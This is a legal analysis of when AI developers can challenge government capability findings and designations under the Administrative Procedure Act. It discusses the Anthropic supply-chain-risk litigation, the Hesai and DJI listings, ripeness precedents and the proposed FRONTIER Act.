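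There is good evidence of pressure but much weaker evidence that the label caused it, because the events took place before the White House had finished the framework. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the action against Fable to a report that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, rather than to a formal test or an agreed threshold. OpenAI may well have feared similar treatment, but a company that gives in to an informal request has not received a legal order. Congress had also not made participation compulsory by early December.

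The order gives the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role, through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it does not make Commerce Department review of new models mandatory. The June licence requirement was mandatory, but it came from export control law and covered only Anthropic's two models.

Even that requirement had an uncertain legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries but restricted foreign nationals everywhere. The essay also casts doubt on whether letting someone send questions to a model counts as "releasing" its technology, which the department would have to show for foreign users inside the United States. The company Legion Legaltech raised similar objections in a lawsuit on 23 June.

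### Whether the designation is final

If the NSA Director now told a developer that its model was a covered frontier model, the government could not easily deny that the Director had finished deciding. It would argue instead that the finding has no legal consequences. The developer could release the model the next day without giving anyone early access, and it would face no penalty. The label applies only "for the purposes of this order", and developers' participation under the order is voluntary.

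The developer would reply that the label identifies the models whose release officials want to influence, and that a government request carries an implied threat after what happened to Fable. The developer could cite *Appalachian Power* if officials began treating every designated model as needing permission, but it would currently have little evidence of this. If officials tried to block a release because of the label alone, the developer would do better to challenge that decision than the label. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system without statutory authority, which the order does not invoke.

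Others might later base their own decisions on the label. A bank could insist on a contract that lets it cancel if the government designates the model. The cancellation would change the developer's contractual rights, but a court following *Flue-Cured* would attribute that change to the bank's choice of terms. A federal purchasing officer who preferred an undesignated model would also be making an independent choice. The label might even help sales, because the order calls for officials to help agencies, hospitals and utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer could therefore conceivably want to challenge a refusal to designate its model.

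The designation would probably become final if a binding rule automatically attached a consequence to it. For example, a purchasing regulation might prohibit federal agencies from buying any covered frontier model unless the developer had given the government 30 days' access before release. The Director's decision would then determine whether agencies could lawfully buy the model, and no purchasing officer could decide otherwise. If the regulation merely allowed officers to consider the label, the developer would have to rely on the FAA cases. If the consequence were an export restriction, the developer would also face the exemption of export controls from APA review.

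### Published government evaluations

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models before release by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The centre has also published reports on models' capabilities. After the June order, officials told it to pause these reports while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised.

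A published CAISI evaluation resembles an EPA guide ranking respirators that the D.C. Circuit declined to review in *Industrial Safety Equipment Association v. EPA* (1988). Manufacturers complained that customers would react to the rankings, but the court held that such reactions did not make the guide reviewable. When the government cited that case in *Tozzi*, the court distinguished it because no law had required the guide and no other regulation depended on it. If CAISI reported that a model could run AI experiments without help, and no statute or regulation gave the report any effect, the developer would almost certainly have no APA claim, even if the report was wrong or ranked a competitor's model as safer.

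The developer might have a claim under its testing agreement, for example if CAISI broke a promise to show the developer a draft or keep certain results confidential. A competitor that had never signed an agreement would have no such claim, even if the same report was unfavorable to it.

An evaluation that CAISI keeps private does the developer less damage in the market than a published one, but it may be more useful to other officials. If CAISI gives a score to the Commerce Department's export control staff and they then restrict the model, the restriction has legal consequences and the score is evidence for it. To argue that the score itself was final, the developer would need to find a rule requiring the staff to follow it.

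### The letter on the website

In the report-only version of the invented example, the Model Evaluation Office posts its letter on 1 March. A hospital group cancels a $40 million contract on 9 March, citing the letter. The developer sues the next day, alleging that the testers gave its model worked solutions.

The cancelled contract should be enough to give the developer standing. The office has also finished deciding, if its director had the power to make the finding. But a court would probably dismiss the APA claim without looking at the worked solutions, because the developer has the same legal rights and duties as it had in February, and would even if it had lost ten such contracts.

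Now suppose that on 1 June a new federal regulation bars agencies from buying any model that the office has placed above the threshold. The March letter now has a legal consequence, and the developer has a good argument that it can challenge the finding. It should file a new suit instead of relying on its March suit, which came too early. It could also challenge the regulation itself, for example by arguing that the purchasing officials had no good reason to rely on a flawed test. If the regulation instead required agencies to weigh the office's findings along with price and performance, the developer might have to wait until an agency rejected its model and then challenge that decision.

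## What a court decided when an AI developer challenged its designation

In August 2026 a federal judge in California had to decide which of several government actions against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were final. The actions included a signed designation, social media posts, and instructions that agencies sent their own staff. None involved measuring what Claude could do, but the rulings show how a court may treat officials who announce a decision about an AI company before completing the paperwork.

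### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree or be designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

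On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency, in a Truth Social post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that companies doing business with the military could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He wrote that the decision was final.

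The formal documents came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that Anthropic received two letters on 4 March because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 statute on supply chain security, gives a similar power. Anthropic challenged each designation on 9 March, in different courts.

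Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August, she decided most of the claims in Anthropic's favour in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### A ban announced on X

Lin held that the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic was final, although Hegseth had announced it in a post and no statute allowed him to impose it. The government conceded that he lacked the authority and argued that he therefore could not have meant the post literally. This argument has some force under *Bennett*, which requires a final action to have legal consequences. The Sacketts risked a statutory fine if they ignored the EPA, but a contractor that kept buying from Anthropic would have broken no statute, so the government could say that the post had not changed anyone's legal position.

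Lin relied first on the post's wording and its author. The head of the department had given an unqualified order with immediate effect, and the government's brief accepted that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". She then considered a company that dealt with both Anthropic and the Pentagon, which would have been violating the order from the day of the post until the March injunction. The Pentagon could have punished it without any formal proceeding by quietly declining to give it more contracts. Several law firms had sent clients alerts about the order, suggesting that defence contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

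She also said that an informal process does not make an action less final. She compared the post with a press release that the D.C. Circuit reviewed in *CropLife America v. EPA* (2003) because the release barred pesticide makers from relying on certain human studies. She added that courts can review an order even if the agency had no authority to issue it. Otherwise, agencies could escape review in the cases where they had most clearly exceeded their powers.

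Lin's reasoning on legal consequences may be harder for a court in Washington to adopt. *California Communities* requires consequences that come from statutes or regulations, but the threat here came from the Pentagon's freedom to choose its contractors. A court there might still agree with Lin, because Hegseth gave companies an order and the EPA's memorandum in *California Communities* did not.

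Suppose the director of the hypothetical Model Evaluation Office posts on X that a model has crossed the threshold and that federal contractors must stop using it that day. Under Lin's reasoning, the developer could sue without waiting for a signed letter, even if the statute gave the director no power to issue that order. If the post announced only the test result, it would be a report-only finding, and Lin's ruling would not help the developer.

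### An instruction to designate

Hegseth's post also directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic. Lin called it "a close call" whether this instruction was final by itself, and she did not decide the question.

The government argued that legal consequences began only when the Pentagon completed the formal process. Section 3252 supports that argument. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. The Pentagon had not begun that process when Hegseth posted. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had told his department to designate the company, rather than to consider whether it should, and that only paperwork remained. Lin found this persuasive.

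The judge found the designation unlawful whether she considered the post and the formal documents together or separately, so she did not have to choose between the two approaches. The choice would matter more if an agency announced a result and then delayed signing it while customers left. If the signed finding is only days away, a developer can avoid the argument with little delay by waiting for it.

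An early announcement can also help the developer later in the case. Michael's memorandum came one business day after the post, and the designation followed the next day. Lin inferred that officials had produced the reasons to justify a conclusion Hegseth had already ordered. A developer could likewise argue that an evaluation office had announced the result before its testers had finished.

### Which agencies had finished deciding

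Anthropic could not sue over Trump's directive under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the President is not an agency. It instead sued the agencies that obeyed him, under a section of the Act that forbids them to impose sanctions or issue orders without legal authority. Judge Lin found that eight civilian agencies and the Pentagon had taken final action, but that Anthropic had not shown this for five other agencies.

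| Agency | What it did | Final action shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Its Secretary announced on X that it was "terminating all use" | Yes |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Its director made a similar announcement on X | Yes |
| State | Told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" | Yes |
| General Services Administration | Told agencies that its AI service would suspend all Anthropic models immediately | Yes |
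| Office of Personnel Management | Announced an immediate block on Claude across the agency | Yes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model, calling its use "strictly prohibited" | Yes |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks for all its users | Yes |
| Energy | Its nuclear security agency paused work involving Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders | Yes |
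| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Said it "will be disabling" Claude and told staff to identify alternatives | No |
| Commerce | Various offices removed Anthropic's products | No |
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Suspended access "until further guidance is received" | No |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Gave instructions to "pull Claude off the website" and make it inaccessible | No |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | No |

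The government called the eight agencies' actions "internal IT housekeeping" and said the agencies were merely choosing among optional AI models. This objection is serious because agencies add and remove software all the time, and a supplier has no general right to stay on an agency's list of approved tools. If every removal were a final order, any company whose product an agency dropped could sue under the APA, and judges would be supervising routine purchasing.

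Lin answered that context mattered, because the agencies had cut ties immediately after the President's directive and one after another had said they were carrying it out. Anthropic had lost them as customers and could no longer seek their business, which she considered an immediate legal effect. Her reasoning would be much weaker if an agency had replaced Claude because a competitor was cheaper.

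She explained the result for the other five in one sentence, saying the evidence did not sufficiently show that they had finished making their decisions. The documents suggest why, as the VA expected further guidance and HHS staff were still working out what depended on Claude. The evidence about Commerce and NASA concerned particular offices or kinds of access. By contrast, the heads of the Treasury and the housing agency had publicly committed their whole organisations, and the nuclear regulator had refused a specific request.

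The division is imperfect. The SEC's instruction seems as complete as the personnel office's announcement, while the Energy Department's nuclear security agency told its teams only to "pause work". The difference may be that the nuclear security agency also sent orders to Anthropic. A developer in this position should try to find out who gave each instruction, how much of the agency it covered and whether anyone still had to confirm it.

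Lin still ruled against the five agencies on Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, which she decided without asking whether the agencies' actions were final. A developer with a real constitutional claim may therefore be able to sue over an agency's interim steps even when the APA claim fails. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the President had acted beyond his powers. Lin cited *Dalton* and held that brief references to procurement statutes and Congress's control of spending were not enough to support that claim.

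### The parallel case in Washington

Anthropic did not need section 704 of the APA for its other case. According to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), the 2018 statute lets a company petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of being notified of its exclusion. Section 3252, by contrast, bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its determination. A Lawfare essay argued that Anthropic had several ways around that bar, and the Pentagon eventually filed its full record publicly.

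On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered Anthropic's direct petition, although the judges said the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and held oral argument on 19 May.

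On 4 June Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsidering the exclusion. Later that month the court joined a second petition to the first. The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket does not include the reason for the second petition, but filing it would have been a sensible precaution in case the government argued that the first was incurably premature.

The court denied both petitions on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that continuing to use Claude posed a national security risk covered by the statute. Judge Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October,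 arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the decision conflicted with Lin's. The court had not ruled on the request as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

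In California, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After her August judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again.

Lin's judgment did not cover the section 4713 exclusion, which stands unless the D.C. Circuit changes its mind. A developer that defeats a capability finding under one statute could similarly remain restricted under another.

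### Hesai and the list of Chinese military companies

Lin relied on a case about another Pentagon designation, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days before her judgment. Each year the Secretary must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, first appeared on the list in January 2024 and sued that May. In October the Secretary removed the company and immediately listed it again, citing new evidence and additional reasons.

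In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's right to due process. The court applied the "stigma-plus" test, under which damage to reputation counts only if the plaintiff has also lost a legal right or can no longer pursue its trade. Hesai had lost the right to compete for certain government contracts, because other statutes bar the Pentagon from buying from listed companies and restrict funding from two other departments. The government objected that Hesai had not named a contract it wanted, but the court said that being disqualified from consideration was enough.

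The Secretary therefore had to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the listing final. He could postpone these steps only if he explained a particular need for delay. The government suggested that companies with advance notice might hide their foreign ties, but the judges noted that Hesai already knew of the Pentagon's interest. Hesai also did not have to prove that its response would have changed the result.

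The court did not rule on Hesai's APA claims or discuss finality. The decision still helps a developer show that exclusion from government contracts is a legal consequence and not just lost business. The Secretary published a new list while the appeal was pending, but the court held that this did not end the case, partly because the earlier listing might still be harming the company's reputation. By the same reasoning, an evaluation office could not necessarily end a lawsuit over one finding about a model by issuing a new one.

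Hesai won but stayed on the list. Because of the government's national security concerns, the judges sent the listing back to the Secretary without cancelling it. Four days earlier, the drone maker DJI had lost its due process claim against its own listing. For that claim, it had argued only that the listing broadly prevented it from pursuing its trade, which is harder to prove. DJI won on one of its other points but also stayed on the list, according to McNabb (2026), in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*.

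A third listed company, WuXi AppTec, succeeded more quickly under the APA. On 7 August a district judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing the company's listing after finding factual flaws in all three of the Pentagon's reasons (Ropes & Gray, 2026). A developer that can show a finding rests on factual errors may therefore get faster relief from an APA claim than from a complaint about missing notice.

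### How a capability finding would differ

Retaliation and due process were the main issues in Anthropic's case. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memorandum cited its public statements as a reason to distrust it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. A developer challenging a routine test result would rarely have evidence like this.

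A developer challenging a capability threshold finding would also face a stronger technical case than Anthropic did. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government later stopped relying on that claim, because Anthropic had no access to models already running on Pentagon systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. An evaluation office would normally have test scores and a written method, which judges would be more reluctant to second-guess.

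The stigma-plus test might not suit a capability finding either. Hesai's label implied ties to a foreign military, and Anthropic's implied that it was an adversary of the United States. A research-automation finding is less clearly damaging, and a report-only finding would not take away any legal right even if it hurt the developer's reputation.

The due process rulings would help a developer most if a finding automatically disqualified it from government contracts and also harmed its reputation. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding if officials had shown it their reasons first. The developer in the invented example could argue the same about the worked solutions, because before the director signed, it would need to see what the testers had given its model. An office might answer that revealing its test tasks would spoil them for later use.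 Under *Hesai*, it would have to explain why that danger justified withholding the evidence from this developer, unless it had classified the tasks.

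## Whether the dispute is ripe

A court can agree that a capability threshold finding is final and still dismiss the developer's suit because the dispute isn't ripe. Ripeness depends partly on what the developer objects to and how waiting would harm it, so a judge might decide one objection to a finding now and dismiss another as premature.

### The drug labels and the cosmetics factories

The modern ripeness test comes from a dispute over drug names. In 1962 Congress required makers of prescription drugs to print a drug's "established name", usually its generic name, on labels and other printed material. The Commissioner of Food and Drugs issued a regulation requiring the established name every time the brand name appeared. Thirty-seven manufacturers and their trade association sued before anyone had enforced the regulation, arguing that Congress had not required the established name to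 appear that often.

In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court allowed the suit by five votes to three. Justice Harlan's opinion required courts to consider whether the issues are fit for judicial decision and what hardship the parties would suffer if the court waited. The labelling issue was fit because the regulation was final and both sides treated the case as a dispute about what Congress meant. The companies also faced clear hardship, because they had to either change all their labels and advertising, destroy printed stock and invest in new printing type, or carry on as before and risk criminal and civil penalties.

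The government called this "mere financial expense" and promised not to prosecute anyone. Harlan answered that the regulation was aimed at these companies and required significant changes to their everyday business, and that a promise made after the suit began could not defeat the suit. He added that public confidence matters especially in the drug industry, so making companies wait to raise their objection as a defence to an enforcement action might harm them severely and unnecessarily.

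The government also feared that early suits would delay a public health law. Harlan replied that filing a suit does not suspend a regulation, and that a court would surely refuse to postpone the regulation if delay would endanger the public. Justice Fortas, who dissented with two colleagues, called this "cold comfort" because he expected some judge somewhere to give in to the industry's pleas of hardship. Under *Abbott*, an office that fears similar delays in regulating dangerous models should oppose a stay rather than try to keep the developer out of court.

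In *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner* (1967), decided the same day, the Court threw out a challenge to another regulation from the same agency. The regulation let the Commissioner suspend certification of colour additives for any company that refused inspectors free access to its factories, processes and formulae. Cosmetics makers argued that Congress had repeatedly declined to give the agency that power. Harlan accepted that the regulation was final and that the objection was legal, but held that the dispute was not ripe.

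The regulation said only that the Commissioner "may" suspend certification. Nobody knew whether or when he would order an inspection, or what reasons he would give. Whether the statute justified the regulation depended partly on the agency's enforcement problems and its safeguards for trade secrets, which a judge could assess better once the regulation had been applied to a particular company. The companies did not have to do anything in advance, and one that turned an inspector away faced at most a suspension that it could promptly challenge. Harlan contrasted the regulation with rules that affect "primary conduct", for instance by making companies negotiate contracts, test or replace ingredients, or compile special records.

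In *Gardner v. Toilet Goods Association* (1967), however, Harlan held that the cosmetics makers' challenge to three other regulations in the same lawsuit was ripe. These regulations widened the definition of a colour additive, so that many more products needed clearance before sale. One company, Kolmar Laboratories, said it would have to list more than 2,700 formulae, at a cost of about $7 million in fees and up to $42 million in tests. The lower courts suspected exaggeration, but Harlan thought the burden of paperwork, testing and record-keeping would still be substantial.

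### What later plaintiffs would have lost by waiting

In *Abbott* the companies would have had to spend money or risk punishment while they waited. The Sierra Club had a weaker complaint about a plan for the Wayne National Forest in Ohio. The plan opened 126,000 acres to logging and projected that loggers would cut about 8,000 of them over ten years, but it did not itself authorise any logging. The Forest Service first had to propose a site, study the environmental effects, hear objections and make a separate decision, which opponents could challenge in court.

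In *Ohio Forestry Association, Inc. v. Sierra Club* (1998), Justice Breyer wrote for the Court that the Sierra Club's challenge to a Forest Service plan was not ripe. The plan did not command anyone to do anything, change anyone's legal powers or expose anyone to liability. By waiting, the Sierra Club would mainly lose the convenience of fighting one case instead of many, which the Court did not consider enough to justify early review. Breyer also found that an early ruling could interfere with the Forest Service's work, because the agency might still revise the plan or apply it in unexpected ways.

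This decision weakens the case of a developer that challenges a finding before the government issues the order it permits. Breyer acknowledged that the plan made logging more likely, since no logging could take place without it, but still told the Sierra Club to wait. A finding that the Secretary of Commerce needs before restricting a model plays much the same role as the plan.

Five years later, companies that ran hotels, restaurants and shops in national parks had even less success with a purely legal question. A federal statute gives government contractors a fresh review of disputed decisions, interest on successful claims and quicker procedures for small disputes. The National Park Service stated in a regulation that the statute did not cover park concessions. The companies' association argued that its members needed to know their rights before deciding what to bid for a contract.

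In the Supreme Court's *National Park Hospitality Association v. Department of the Interior* (2003), Justice Thomas wrote that uncertainty about whether a rule is valid is not hardship. He reasoned that a contrary rule would overwhelm courts with requests for advice, because companies could price most deals more accurately if a few legal doubts were resolved. The regulation did not change how anyone ran a hotel, and the Park Service did not administer the contracts statute. Although the regulation was final and the question was "a purely legal one", the Court also wanted a dispute about a particular contract.

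The other three justices thought the legal question was ready to decide. Justice Stevens still agreed that the suit should fail, because the association had not named a single company that had changed or withheld a bid. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, would have let it continue because he considered higher bidding costs a real and present harm. A developer can respond to Stevens's objection with evidence of specific contracts, prices and dates. It can't rely on the government overlooking ripeness, because the court can raise the issue, as the justices did in *National Park* when they asked for extra briefs on it.

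### The doubt that *Driehaus* raised

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of ripeness. Constitutional ripeness comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real disputes, and it overlaps heavily with standing's injury requirement. Prudential ripeness is a judge-made reason for declining a case that the Constitution allows the court to hear. Much of the argument about fitness and hardship concerns prudential ripeness, a doctrine whose future is uncertain.

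The doubt arose in a case about an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns. An anti-abortion group, Susan B. Anthony List, wanted to put up a billboard accusing a congressman of supporting taxpayer-funded abortion. After a complaint, a panel of the state elections commission found probable cause that the group had broken the law. The group challenged the law on free speech grounds, and the Sixth Circuit dismissed the case as unripe.

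In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal of an advocacy group's challenge to Ohio's ban on false campaign statements. The Court found a credible threat that the state would enforce the law against similar speech in future, which was enough for Article III. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, said that dismissing the case on prudential grounds would be "in some tension" with the courts' duty to decide cases within their jurisdiction. The Court did not decide whether the prudential ripeness doctrine should survive, because the group easily met its fitness and hardship tests.

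Lower courts have mostly kept applying the doctrine of prudential ripeness. In *Tao v. Arovast Corporation* (December 2025), the Ninth Circuit treated its precedents on the doctrine as binding despite "any uncertainty about [the doctrine's] life expectancy". In August 2026 the Sixth Circuit still listed constitutional and prudential ripeness separately when it found a property owner's claims against Nashville ripe, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

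Edmonds (2025), in *Prudence or Abdication?*, hoped for an answer from a case about a New Jersey subpoena for the names of a religious charity's donors. The Supreme Court decided that case in April 2026 by finding that the charity had already suffered an injury (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). It also held that the case was ripe and rejected the state's comparison with the rule that property owners must first get a final decision from local officials, according to inversecondemnation's *SCOTUS Gives Takings Ripeness Hints in First Amendment Opinion* (2026). The issue has since returned in *Grand v. City of University Heights*, where the federal government filed a brief in September supporting the person suing the city (Sauer, Dhillon and colleagues, *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*,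 2026).

If the Court abandoned prudential ripeness, a developer facing a finding that permits a later order would gain the most, though it would still have to prove finality and standing. A judge might also refuse early relief because injunctions and declaratory judgments would remain discretionary remedies. Harlan originally linked ripeness to that discretion.

### Which objections a court can decide now

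Suppose the statute in the invented example defines the threshold as the ability to complete a research project "without human assistance". The Model Evaluation Office's staff twice restarted the model after a crash, and the office decided that this was not assistance. The developer's objection that the office misread the threshold is fit for decision. A judge can resolve it by reading the statute, as with the dispute over which cosmetics counted as colour additives. The case also has the specific facts that the Court found lacking in *National Park*, because the office has already applied its reading to a named model.

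The objection that testers gave the model worked solutions is more technical. In the colour additives case, Harlan warned that the result might be different if the case raised technical questions that needed a more concrete setting, and in *Ohio Forestry* Breyer did not want judges to work through an elaborate technical plan too soon. The government could also cite *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry*, an older case where the Court refused to let a manufacturer sue over an official's finding of probable cause that its product was misbranded. Harlan described that suit as interference in the early stages of deciding specific facts.

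A finished capability finding differs from both the forest plan and the finding in *Ewing*. The plan made predictions about many pieces of land, and the *Ewing* finding had no effect until the government brought a case, where the manufacturer could contest it. Here the office has tested one model and reached its conclusion. Waiting for the Secretary's order in October will not make it clearer whether the February test files contained worked solutions, and by then the testers may have forgotten what they did. A factual dispute can be fit for decision if the facts are complete and no re-test is pending.

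The developer might also argue that any ban on using the model internally would exceed the Secretary's powers. That objection can be unripe even though it seems purely legal, like the cosmetics makers' claim that the agency had no power to inspect their formulae. The Secretary might never restrict the model, or might require only extra reporting, so a court would have to imagine the order, the reasons for it and any exemptions. Of the developer's claims, this is usually the least fit for review. The main exception is a duty-triggering finding under a statute that already spells out the duties and penalties, because the court would then know what it was judging.

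A complaint about procedure can be ripe sooner. If the statute entitled the developer to comment on a draft and the office never sent one, the violation is complete. Justice Breyer wrote that when a statute guarantees a particular procedure, a claim that officials skipped it "can never get riper". The developer would still need a final finding to bring that claim under the APA.

Courts can consider a developer's objection to the test separately from its objection to future sanctions, as they did with the four cosmetics regulations. The developer should therefore plead the two objections separately and explain why each can or cannot wait.

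### Which burdens count as hardship

If the statute makes the developer stop using the model in its own research, and fines it $1 million a day for continuing, the burden closely resembles the one in *Abbott*. The developer must change how its staff work or risk penalties, and that same risk counted towards finality in *Sackett* and *Hawkes*. If the finding only permits a later order and the developer pauses as a precaution, the government will argue that nobody told it to stop. That argument would probably succeed under *Toilet Goods* and *Ohio Forestry*.

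A legal ban on release should also count as hardship, particularly because a later victory can't give the developer back the months in which its model was competitive. In *Toilet Goods*, Harlan found no such irreversible harm. A company that holds a model back because the Secretary might object has a weaker case, since it is guessing what the Secretary will do. Evidence of the Secretary's intentions could strengthen that case. In *Abbott*, the agency's lawyer had told the district court that companies were expected to comply, and a written warning that the Secretary intended to restrict every model above the threshold might have a similar effect.

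Spending on security measures can count toward ripeness when the alternative is a penalty, as Kolmar's testing costs show. The developer needs evidence of the burden, but not a perfect estimate. The cosmetics makers lost on the inspection rule partly because they didn't tell the Court how a suspension would affect them, such as how large a stock of certified additives they held. If the developer buys the same security measures because a bank demands them, a judge would more likely treat the money as an ordinary business expense.

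None of these decisions concerned disclosure to investors. Harlan did give weight to reputation in the colour additives case, where the companies feared an announcement that their cosmetics had been seized as "adulterated". But those companies also faced legal duties and penalties. If the capability statute itself required disclosure, the developer could point to a change in its conduct, though drafting a notice costs little. If general securities law required it, the government could call disclosure a normal part of raising money from the public. A fall in the share price would then look more like the uncertainty in *National Park* than the choice in *Abbott*.

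Courts also treat some burdens of waiting as ordinary, even when they are large. A developer can't establish hardship merely by showing that one suit now would be cheaper than several later, or that its managers could plan better if they knew the answer.

### When finality and ripeness come apart

Suppose federal inspectors may enter an AI developer's offices only if the Model Evaluation Office has found one of its models above the threshold. The director's letter of 1 March makes that finding, so the developer can no longer legally turn inspectors away. The developer has a good argument that the letter is final. But no inspection is planned, and the only penalty for refusing one is suspension from a government testing programme, which the developer could appeal before it took effect.

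If the developer sues because inspectors might copy its training code, the dispute is probably unripe. A judge doesn't yet know whether the inspectors will ask for the code, why they would want it or how they would protect it. An objection to the worked solutions is harder to classify because the facts are complete, but the developer does not yet have to do anything differently. Justice Stevens thought hardship mattered much less once an issue was fit for decision, while the majority in *National Park* considered hardship first and found its absence important. A court following the majority could dismiss even this objection.

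A dispute can also be ripe when the agency's action is not final, although this is rare in an APA case because Harlan treated finality as part of fitness for review. The dispute in *Soundboard* looked ripe in most respects, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed it because FTC staff had written the challenged letter, so it was not final agency action.

As in Anthropic's case, a constitutional claim might not depend on the agency's action being final. The probable-cause finding in *Driehaus* was about as preliminary as the FTC's "reason to believe" in *Standard Oil*, but the anti-abortion group could sue because it was challenging the speech law itself. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC*, the Supreme Court let a company challenge an agency's structure in court while the agency's case against it was under way, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

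Suppose the AI statute bars companies from publishing research about any model above the threshold without official approval. The office sends the developer a draft finding and threatens to enforce the ban. The developer could ask a court to strike down the ban without waiting for the director to sign the finding. But it would have to wait for the signature before arguing under the APA that the testers had given its model worked solutions.

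## Statutes that fix when a developer may sue

Most arguments about finality and ripeness arise because a statute does not specify when the affected company may sue, which Congress could do in a sentence. Section 704 lets courts review any action that another statute makes reviewable, so Congress could let a developer challenge even a report-only finding on the day it appears, if the developer had suffered a concrete injury. Congress could also declare that a step is not final, or bar review until some later event. One of the most detailed AI bills of 2026 would do both.

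Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

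### What the Secretary has to find

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This finding concerns the model's danger as well as its ability. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the three state laws do, by the casualties or damage from a single incident and by a similar short list of causes.

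The Model Evaluation Office's letter of 1 March would not be enough for such an order. A developer could accept that its model can automate research and still deny that this puts anyone in danger. But the bill defines "imminent" more loosely than its ordinary meaning. It requires a "present or impending" risk, so the government could argue that only the risk has to exist now, even if the catastrophe itself might be a long way off.

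The closest thing in section 8 to a capability threshold finding is a "technical assessment". If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the danger, officials must apply them to the developer's model and attach the results to the written finding. The assessment imposes no obligations, so a court would almost certainly treat it as an intermediate step and review it together with the final order.

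A licensed private verifier could also start the process. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. If the verifier decided a model's precautions were so inadequate that they posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. The developer could not use the APA to challenge the referral before the Secretary acted on it, as with other private evaluators' conclusions. The bill gives verifiers immunity from claims over catastrophes that occur, but this immunity would not clearly cover a careless referral about a danger that never existed.

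### The timetable in the July bill

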